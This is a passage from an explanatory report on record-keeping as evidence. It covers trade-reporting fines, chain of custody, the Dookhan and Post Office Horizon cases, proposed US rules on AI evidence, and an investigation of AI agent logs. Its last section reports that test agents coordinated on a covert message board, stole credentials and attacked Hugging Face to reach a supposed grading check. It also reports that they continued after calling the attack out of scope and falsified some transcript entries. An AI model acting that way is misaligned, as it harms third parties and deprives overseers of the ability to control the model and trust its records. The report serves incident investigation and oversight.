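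Firms must also keep records of their own orders and trades for five years. These records can fill in an order's history before it reached a venue, including the client's original instruction.

RTS 25, as adopted, required firms using high-frequency trading techniques to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time and to record events to the microsecond. The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. The electronic limits are much tighter than the one for US brokers, so a European investigator can more often tell which of two fast traders acted first.

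RTS 6, which governs firms that engage in algorithmic trading, comes closest to specifying what an algorithm's identifier refers to. A firm must record when each material change to its trading software was made, what changed, who made the change and who approved it. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order it sent to a venue, so that it can cancel the right orders in an emergency. High-frequency firms must keep their own detailed record of every order for five years.

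These records can lead an investigator from a program to the people who changed it or approved the change. If an algorithm started buying suspiciously on a Tuesday and the change history shows that an engineer altered it on Monday with a manager's approval, the investigator can question both of them. But RTS 6 doesn't cover programs that only choose investments for a person to buy by hand. PORTSEL07 is one of these, because Mr Bauer placed the order himself. The bank must name it in field 57, but RTS 6 doesn't require the bank to record who changed it, and the identifier is much less useful if nobody has kept that history.

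### Errors that lasted for years

Firms send their reports to the regulator every working day, but judging by the FCA's penalties, the regulator does not always notice mistakes quickly.

| Firm | Fine | Errors | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs International (2019) | £34.3 million | 220.2 million | November 2007 to March 2017 |
| UBS (2019) | £27.6 million | 135.8 million | November 2007 to May 2017 |
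| Sigma Broking (2025) | £1.09 million | 924,584 reports inaccurate or incomplete | December 2018 to December 2023 |
| Infinox Capital (2025) | £99,200 | 46,053 reports missing | October 2022 to March 2023 |

The FCA found similar weaknesses at Goldman Sachs and UBS. Both banks managed changes to their systems poorly, did not keep stored details of clients and products up to date, and did not test whether their reports were complete and accurate. The FCA did not accuse either bank of hiding trades. Many of the errors were reports of trades that the banks had no duty to report. UBS made about 49 million of these, besides getting nearly 87 million other reports wrong.

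Sigma set up its reporting system incorrectly, and almost every report it sent over five years was faulty. Infinox, the first firm the FCA fined under MiFIR's reporting rules, left out trades that went through one of its corporate accounts. The FCA discovered the omission through its own review of the data.

The fines come to about 16p per error for Goldman Sachs, 20p for UBS, £1.18 for Sigma and £2.15 for Infinox. These sums are small compared with the cost of a reliable reporting system at a large bank, although the banks also had to pay for repairs. The errors occurred even though the FCA could fine firms and received their reports daily. A faulty report can look normal if a program fills every field with a plausible value, and someone has to compare it with the firm's trading records to find the mistake.

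National regulators decide penalties in the EU. MiFID II requires countries to allow maximum fines on a firm of at least €5 million or up to 10% of its annual turnover.

A firm that finds an error also has to correct its past reports, usually going back five years. The FCA is reducing that to three years, which it expects will cut the number of resubmitted reports by a third. Investigators looking at older trades will then have to allow for mistakes that firms knew about but did not correct. Under guidance in the new British rules, a firm should also have a process for finding the cause of an error, fixing it and preventing a repeat.

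### Plans to simplify the reports

The FCA (2026) estimates that these reports cost British industry £493 million a year and expects its changes to cut that to about £385 million. Its final rules, published on 3 August 2026, reduce the 65 fields to 52 but keep those for investment and execution decisions. The dropped fields include several that repeat information available elsewhere and others, such as the short-sale marker, that firms often filled in badly and the FCA seldom used. Firms will also no longer have to report currency derivatives, for which the FCA already gets better data under another law, or seven million instruments that trade only in the EU.

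The new regime starts on 3 April 2028, but firms can already stop filing some reports. The FCA followed up in October 2026 with a consultation on guidance and a draft technical format. It took comments until 6 November and plans to publish the full guidance by 3 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*.

The EU is considering a larger change but is further from making it. Firms may have to report a derivatives trade under both MiFIR and EMIR, the EU's derivatives law, while a third law, the SFTR, covers securities lending and similar deals. On 2 July 2026, after a year of consultation, ESMA (2026) recommended combining the three systems so that firms would "report once". It estimated net savings of €250 million to €1 billion a year and expected firms to recover the cost of the change within three to four years. The estimates rest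 on a wide range for current spending, €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

In August, Wilkes (2026) noted in *Report once* that critics expect the merger to bring little benefit and to fit badly with proposals for only one side of a trade to report. One-sided reporting would save more work, but for MiFIR it would also remove a cross-check and possibly the record of who or what decided on the side that no longer reports. The FCA similarly refused to exempt fund managers and other investing firms from reporting, because it needs their data to monitor the market and their brokers cannot supply all of it.

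The EU plan still needed new legislation in November 2026, according to Dillon Eustace's *MiFID Monitor* (2026). On ESMA's optimistic timetable, lawmakers would finish by mid-2028 and firms would start using the combined reports in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. In the meantime, ESMA proposes smaller steps, such as a three-year limit on corrections and less enforcement for fields of little value. It has put off designing the new templates, so how EU reports will identify decision-makers after 2031 is undecided.

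## What does a chain of custody prove?

A chain of custody is the record of everyone who handled an item of evidence. It helps a criminal court decide whether the item is the one that someone collected and whether it has changed since then in a way that matters. Courts use this record because a bag of drugs may pass through half a dozen people's hands before a jury sees it, and any of them could lose it, confuse it with another bag or tamper with it. A trade report, by contrast, goes straight from the firm that wrote it to a regulator.

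### One bag of powder

In a hypothetical American case, Officer Reyes stops a car and finds a bag of white powder under the driver's seat. Six months later, the bag arrives in court with this record.

| When | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 21:40 | Officer Reyes | Found the powder, photographed it, sealed it in evidence bag 30417 and initialled the seal |
| 4 March, 23:15 | Reyes to Dunn, police property clerk | Dunn found the seal intact, weighed the bag at 31.2 g and put it in locker 12 |
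| 11 March, 09:05 | Dunn to Officer Cole | Cole signed for the bag to take it to the state laboratory |
| 11 March, 10:20 | Cole to Ahmed, laboratory evidence clerk | Ahmed found the seal intact and the weight still 31.2 g |
| 19 March, 13:30 | Ahmed to Park, chemist | Park signed for the bag to test the powder |
| 19 March, 16:10 | Park to Ahmed | Park had cut the bag open away from the first seal, used 0.4 g, resealed the bag and initialled the new seal |
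| 25 March, 11:00 | Ahmed to Cole | Cole signed for the bag to return it |
| 25 March, 12:10 | Cole to Dunn | Dunn found both seals intact, weighed the bag at 30.8 g and put it in locker 12 |
| 9 September, 08:30 | Dunn to Reyes | Reyes signed for the bag to take it to the trial |

Each handover records who gave up the bag and who took it, so the record shows who had the bag at every moment. The bag number and initials identify the item, and the seals and weights show its condition. The bag changed because Park opened it and used some of the powder, as her entry records. An unexplained loss of 9 g would be more serious, especially since American drug penalties often depend on weight.

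A pistol with a serial number needs a less detailed chain of custody, because a witness can recognise it in court. One white powder looks much like another, so the record is needed to show that the powder in court is the powder that was collected. Computer files also need such a record, since an altered copy can look exactly like the original.

The record starts when Reyes seals the bag. It can't show whether the powder belonged to the driver, whether Reyes planted it, or whether Park's test was right.

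### How much proof a judge needs

Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. In American federal courts, Rule 901(a), printed in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires that party to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. If a reasonable jury could conclude that a bag came from a particular car, for example, the jury sees the bag and decides whether it did, even if the judge is not convinced.

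Even this low threshold may be higher than the rule's wording requires. In a law review article, Johnson (2025) argues that a party has to give evidence only for what it claims about the item, and that courts are wrong to demand evidence for every fact that makes the item relevant.

Gaps in the record usually affect an item's weight (how far the jury believes it), not its admissibility (whether the jury sees it). In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), a federal appeals court considered marijuana that the Coast Guard had seized from a trawler. One of the federal agents who had handled the marijuana never testified, but the court upheld its use as evidence because the rest of the testimony made it improbable that anyone had swapped it or tampered with it.

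If courts required testimony from everyone who handled the evidence, a sound case could collapse because a clerk had moved abroad. The defence can question the other witnesses about the gap, and jurors can draw their own conclusions. Courts also tend to presume that officials handled evidence properly unless something suggests otherwise. If Officer Cole could not be found, the matching seals and weights would probably be enough without his testimony. If the bag had reached the laboratory 9 g lighter with a torn seal, a judge might well exclude it.

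The US Supreme Court returned to these gaps in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), where prosecutors had used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the defendant had a right to question the analysts in person. The dissenters feared that everyone who had touched a sample would now have to appear. The majority replied in a footnote that prosecutors may choose which steps in the chain are important enough to prove, but that any testimony they offer on those steps must come from a live witness if the defendant objects. In the invented case, the prosecutor could leave Cole out, but could not replace him with a statement he had signed for the trial.

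### Copying a disk without changing it

Switching on a seized laptop alters files on its disk, so a forensic examiner tries not to. The examiner usually removes the disk and connects it through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the disk but not write to it. The examiner then copies every bit, including the remains of deleted files, and computes a hash of the original and of the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. The original goes into storage, and the examiner analyzes the copy. Before trial, someone computes the hash again to check that nothing has changed.

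The main international guidance, ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), recommends a custody record that identifies the evidence and shows who had access to it, when and where, who checked it out of storage and why. Examiners should also document their work well enough for someone else to check it and, where possible, repeat it. The guidance allows for unavoidable changes. For example, an examiner often has to read a phone while it is running, which changes the data on it. The examiner should then record what changed, who was responsible and why the change was necessary.

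Some solid-state disks erase deleted data on their own whenever they have power, even behind a write blocker, so two hashes of the same disk can differ even if nobody has tampered with it. Delay is also a problem. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* reports that more than 20,000 devices are waiting for analysis in the UK, and quotes the committee's finding that criminal cases are collapsing, often because evidence is missing or damaged.

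A hash also covers only the time after somebody computed it. This matters more for an agent's log than for a laptop, because there is usually no disk to seize. An employee of the operator exports entries from a database, and the hash starts with the export. If the bookkeeping firm in the dental case hashed its log when the supplier complained, the hash would reveal any later edit but none from the two weeks before. (Some log designs link hashes as each entry is written to close this gap.)

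Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Courts, 2024) have let a party authenticate digital evidence with a signed certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate usually states that the hashes of the original and the copy match. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, such as a server's list of logins, and the certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result.

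If the dental case came before an American court, an engineer at the bookkeeping firm could certify that the firm's harness logs every output of the invoice agent, and that the file in court is an exact copy of that log. Even if both certifications were true, the court would still not know which invoice the agent had read.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) does not settle whether a record's content is right, although the rule's reference to "an accurate result" suggests that it does. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), writing as chair of the judges and lawyers who draft these rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but "does not assure reliability". An older rule, 901(b)(9), has the same problem because it lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system is accurate. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal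 Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review article, the committee's own adviser agreed that the wording mixes up authenticity and reliability, but he advised against repeal because it might make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

### A chemist who skipped the tests

Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 as a chemist at the Massachusetts drug laboratory in Jamaica Plain, Boston, which had produced the certificates in *Melendez-Diaz*. She later admitted that for two or three years she had grouped similar-looking samples from different cases, tested a few and reported results for all of them. She had also contaminated samples on purpose, and had turned at least a few negative results positive.

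The laboratory required a second chemist to confirm each result on a more precise machine. But the first chemist prepared the material for that machine, so when Dookhan did the first tests, she controlled what her colleague checked.

The custody record for one of Dookhan's samples could be perfect. The police sealed the bag, a clerk signed for it, Dookhan signed it out and back in, and the weights agreed. She made the false statement in the certificate, which she wrote while the bag was properly in her possession.

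Custody records did help expose her. In June 2011 she took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, then forged a colleague's initials in the log book to cover the gap. The laboratory stopped her testing, but prosecutors did not hear about the incident until early 2012. Supervisors had seen for years that she reported testing far more samples than her colleagues, a warning sign that did not appear in any single sample's record.

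A state review identified more than 40,000 people whose cases the chemist Annie Dookhan might have affected. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years. Most people convicted of drug offences had pleaded guilty, so nobody had questioned the chemist in court in their cases. In 2014 the state's highest court accepted that a defendant could probably never show what she had done to a particular sample. It ruled that defendants who wanted to withdraw guilty pleas could rely on her signature on the drug certificate as proof of misconduct in their own case. In April 2017 the court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

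### The Post Office's accounts

In Britain, software put the false statements into the record. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run branches as independent business people, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of people wrongly pursued at over 900.

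One fault in Horizon came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A sub-postmaster was recording the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when the screen froze, and repeated presses of the same key made Horizon record the transfer four times. The accounts now showed £32,000 received, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. A discrepancy of a few hundred pounds in a busy week would have been harder to notice, and the sub-postmaster would still have had to explain it.

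Fujitsu's standard witness statement for prosecutions described how staff recalculated a checksum when they retrieved a branch's records, to confirm that the data had not changed since Horizon stored them. The check could pass even if the records included a transfer that had never taken place. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and some of these looked as though the sub-postmaster had made them.

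In a civil case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The law excluded about 100 prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which was still reviewing them in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

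### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, as Computer Weekly explains, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the machine was operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while Horizon was still being rolled out to Post Office branches.

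The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the repeal in 1997. It reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data, but Horizon's errors were often neither. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect and the presumption questionable from the start. It also describes a fault in the courts' own computer system that caused evidence to disappear or be overwritten, and that officials allegedly covered up.

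The presumption can be rebutted. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence* explains that if the defence shows that the software may not have been working, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But that is hard for the defence to show. A sub-postmaster could see that the total was wrong but not why, and the records of Horizon's faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

The presumption is also practical. Without it, prosecutors might have to prove that the software behind every breath test, phone record and shop camera was sound. The old section 69 could require this even when nobody doubted the machine. A compromise would be to make the party relying on a system disclose its known faults and change history, and to demand full proof only when these reveal a problem.

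In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), asking for views on changing the law. Responses closed that April, and in September 2026 the government's website still listed no outcome.

The Ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. That boundary would be hard to draw. Horizon recorded a clerk's keystrokes and generated the balance from them, and the fault at Dalmellington was in what looked like plain recording. An agent log also mixes the two. The harness records the text of an incoming invoice, while a model generates the agent's statement that it has paid the supplier.

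### What the other side may inspect

An English prosecutor must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or helping the defence. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it decided what met that test.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in 2010 accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon and repeatedly asked for more of its data, and judges refused to halt the case over the data the Post Office had not provided. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. Fujitsu kept a log of Horizon's known errors, but sub-postmasters' lawyers obtained it only years later, in the civil case. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction along with the other 38, because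 the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew.

US federal criminal rules give defendants a more specific right to inspect and copy data that the prosecution plans to use at trial or that is material to the defence. The Constitution also requires prosecutors to hand over important evidence that favours the accused. A party that relies on a certificate under Rule 902(13) or 902(14) must give notice and make the record available, so that the other side has a fair chance to challenge it.

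Access to the record may not be enough to find the fault. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to give defence experts the source code of a program it used to analyse mixed DNA samples. An expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without notifying the user or showing this in the printed result. In the dental case, an expert for the practice would similarly need the settings of the bookkeeping firm's harness to learn that it discards the agent's inputs.

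AI may also come to decide what a defendant gets to see. Investigators now search millions of files for material they must disclose, and the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* set out the UK government's reforms in July 2026. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a tool that searches five million documents for knowledge of a fraud. It may find every email that contains the word "scheme" but miss an ordinary-looking one that clears the accused. The defence could question an investigator who made that mistake, but the tool's ranking method may be a trade secret that even the prosecutor has never seen.

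### Proposed American rules for AI evidence

Under Rule 702, an expert can testify in federal court only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable. A party might avoid that test by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert, either with a certificate or through an employee who only ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to such evidence.

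The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Civil liberties and bar groups thought the need was already urgent, especially in criminal cases. Others objected that the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. Trial lawyers warned that it could cover location data and security footage that courts routinely accept, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some feared that expert costs would favour rich litigants.

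On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not send it forward. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and requires notice to the other side. Under its explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party can get access to the system.

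The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October. They struggled to separate AI from ordinary software, and the committee appeared split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest possible start more than three years away.

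Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover most of an agent log, because a list of messages and payments is a record, not an expert's opinion. It would cover an AI system's conclusion from the four dental logs that the invoice agent was at fault. That conclusion would have little chance of meeting the rule's standard, because the automatic method that Chen and colleagues tested usually failed to find the faulty step even with full logs.

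The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, which it defines broadly enough to include fabricated text. A party that alleges a fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had encountered such a challenge, which is partly why the committee is waiting.

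The draft works better for videos than for agent logs. Someone who appears in a fake video can often show that they were elsewhere, and an expert can examine the images. A fabricated log entry is a line of plain text, and the operator that could most easily have written it may hold the only copy. The dental practice would have to find evidence of fabrication before the court would make the bookkeeping firm prove more than Rule 901(a) already requires.

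## What did agent logs show in the Hugging Face incident?

In summer 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the logs of AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents when they broke in. The case shows what such logs can teach investigators, and how much investigators depend on the company that keeps them.

### What an investigator needs from a log

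Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs to find the cause of an agent incident. The activity log should hold all of the model's inputs and outputs, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning text and the actions. Each entry needs a time and identifiers for the user, the session and the model. The harness's filters and other components need their own logs, because any of them may have changed what the model received.

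Investigators also need a history of changes to the system and, in serious cases, access to the same model version so they can try to recreate the failure. For each tool, the developer should keep details of any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use. For a shopping agent, that state would include the contents of the basket.

One case Ezell and colleagues examine is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had recognised that it came from an outsider and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the model's inputs and its reasoning text to tell which had happened.

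Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it to investigate an incident. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things through a user's account. A 30-day limit would have covered the steriliser supplier's complaint, which came within two weeks, but not a fraud that an accountant finds at the end of the year.

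OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store nothing by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Those rules would do less to prevent accidents, since a trustworthy customer's agent can still misread an invoice. The only log of such an accident may be one the customer chose to keep.

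### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, though they did not plan this. The agents worked in sealed environments but could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

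Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages for other agents on the package server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

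On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on those servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they could not establish what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

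OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

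The incident response leaders had not yet understood why the message board mattered. The agents were describing their plans in their reasoning text, but the first alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, from a tool that monitors network activity. Recording more would not have helped much if nobody was reading the transcripts as the agents produced them.

### The victim's record

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used AI agents to read its log of more than 17,000 events. It estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Staff had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen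 credentials inside the company.

A longer timeline followed in late July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, thought it detailed enough to serve as a crash course in modern security. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 9 and 13 July. It rebuilt them from logs on an outside computing service that the agents used, then matched them to its own system logs.

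These records showed what the attackers did but not who they were. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used. OpenAI read the disclosure and, as a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether its own data were affected.

The two companies connected their incidents by luck. Agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story. The stolen credentials worked like a route number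 in the Consolidated Audit Trail, because the same value appeared in both companies' records. But nobody had designed them for that purpose, and nobody compared them until a week after the attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

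1. Which models took part, and were any of them not meant for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate to a significant degree?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The first six resemble questions the investigators had already proposed for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

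The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000.

Their evidence grew with each visit, from about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries to about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries. The final transcripts all included their reasoning text. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Reassembled, the entries came to roughly 63,000 single messages and 6,000 files.

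Until the last visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They were missing important events, as they had warned OpenAI they might be. They didn't learn until the third visit that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts. They also learned then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was one of the most influential agents.

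### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators found out how much was missing by comparing two separate records. The package server kept the messages, and each agent's transcript recorded the actions that had posted them. A message on the server with no matching action in any transcript pointed to a gap in the transcripts. The Consolidated Audit Trail uses a similar check, in which the sender's report reveals that the receiver's report is missing.

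They drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the exact action that posted each one. On the second visit, this test suggested that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated the share at about 30%. It then gathered a much fuller set with a simple text search for transcripts that mentioned the message board.

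With the fuller set, the AI agent found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages. For about six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but not the action itself. Some of those transcripts ended too early, and in other cases a restart of the agent's environment had wiped part of the record. It could not trace one message at all. (The published categories add up to 101, so one message may have been counted twice, but this barely affects the result.)

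The investigators estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but that only a little over 90% of it was recorded, because many transcripts were incomplete.

Both estimates have limits. Given sampling error, one untraced message in a sample of 100 means the true share from missing agents could be as high as about 5%. An AI agent did the matching, and any false match would make the transcripts look more complete than they were. The test also cannot detect agents that joined the attack but never posted, or messages sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on the package server. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face itself, though transcript scans suggested this was a small part of the total.

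Even so, the test was much better than accepting a company's word that its records were complete. An investigator in the dental case could similarly take a sample of handovers from the procurement firm's log and look for each one in the bookkeeping firm's log.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face could see that the attackers were taking private datasets and credentials, but the evidence of their motive was in the reasoning text. Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how their test was marked. Within hours of finding each other, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that the marking program would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way.

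As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not used any such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flags they had calculated. Instead, they broke into another company to get around a check that apparently did not exist. An investigator with only a list of their actions would probably not have discovered this.

An AI model classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. By its count, 97 were seeking information about the marking program or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Another agent's assignment played a part for 25, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Most agents had several reasons, but when the model had to choose a main one, it picked the marking program for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time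 to check these classifications closely.

OpenAI's report differs slightly, explaining the attack mainly as a search for material that would help the agents solve their tasks. It also says the first agent found 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues counted two, though they may have counted different things. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so neither difference reflects an agreed correction.

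The reasoning text also shows that many agents recognised they were going beyond their task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this a form of manipulation. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that had thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

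### What the logs lacked

Of the information that Ezell and colleagues list, the investigators had most of what the agents read and wrote, but much less about the surrounding system.

| Recommended record | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Yes, along with many of the tasks that agents assigned to each other |
| Reasoning text | Yes, and unredacted, according to OpenAI |
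| Tool calls and their results | Most of them |
| Time of each action | No, only an approximate start and end for each run |
| Records from other components | The message board; otherwise, what OpenAI supplied on request |
| Access to the model | Only to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents |
| Training and change history | Outside the agreed questions |

The lack of timestamps is surprising, because they are among the simplest things to record. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them by finding moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and spacing the actions in between evenly.

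They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times and estimating them from the times around them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor guide to accuracy in long stretches without one, and one estimate was off by about nine hours. The method can put the main events in order, but it often can't show which of two agents acted first in a rapid exchange, whereas a broker's clock usually could.

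An unreleased research model powered the other 95% of the agents. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI stopped running the model on 25 July, before the investigators arrived, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would still attack if given the same task with different instructions or a solvable target. They based their finding that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating on transcripts rather than an experiment.

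Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### Investigators who could not read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days or even six months. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. For three of the twelve searches, they had little time to read the latest results.

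The investigators acknowledged that the AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that an early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour look more reasonable than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used as a reader, was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

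They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. When investigators transcribe a cockpit recording, several people listen to the same few hours of sound and can argue over a word. In the Hugging Face incident, the published findings often rest on an AI model's summary of another AI model's log, with only spot checks by a human.

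### The terms OpenAI set

Wijk and colleagues called their work "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, invited them back when they reported gaps, and let them publish findings that reflected badly on its models. The public probably would not otherwise have learned about the agents' mistaken belief or the falsified entries.

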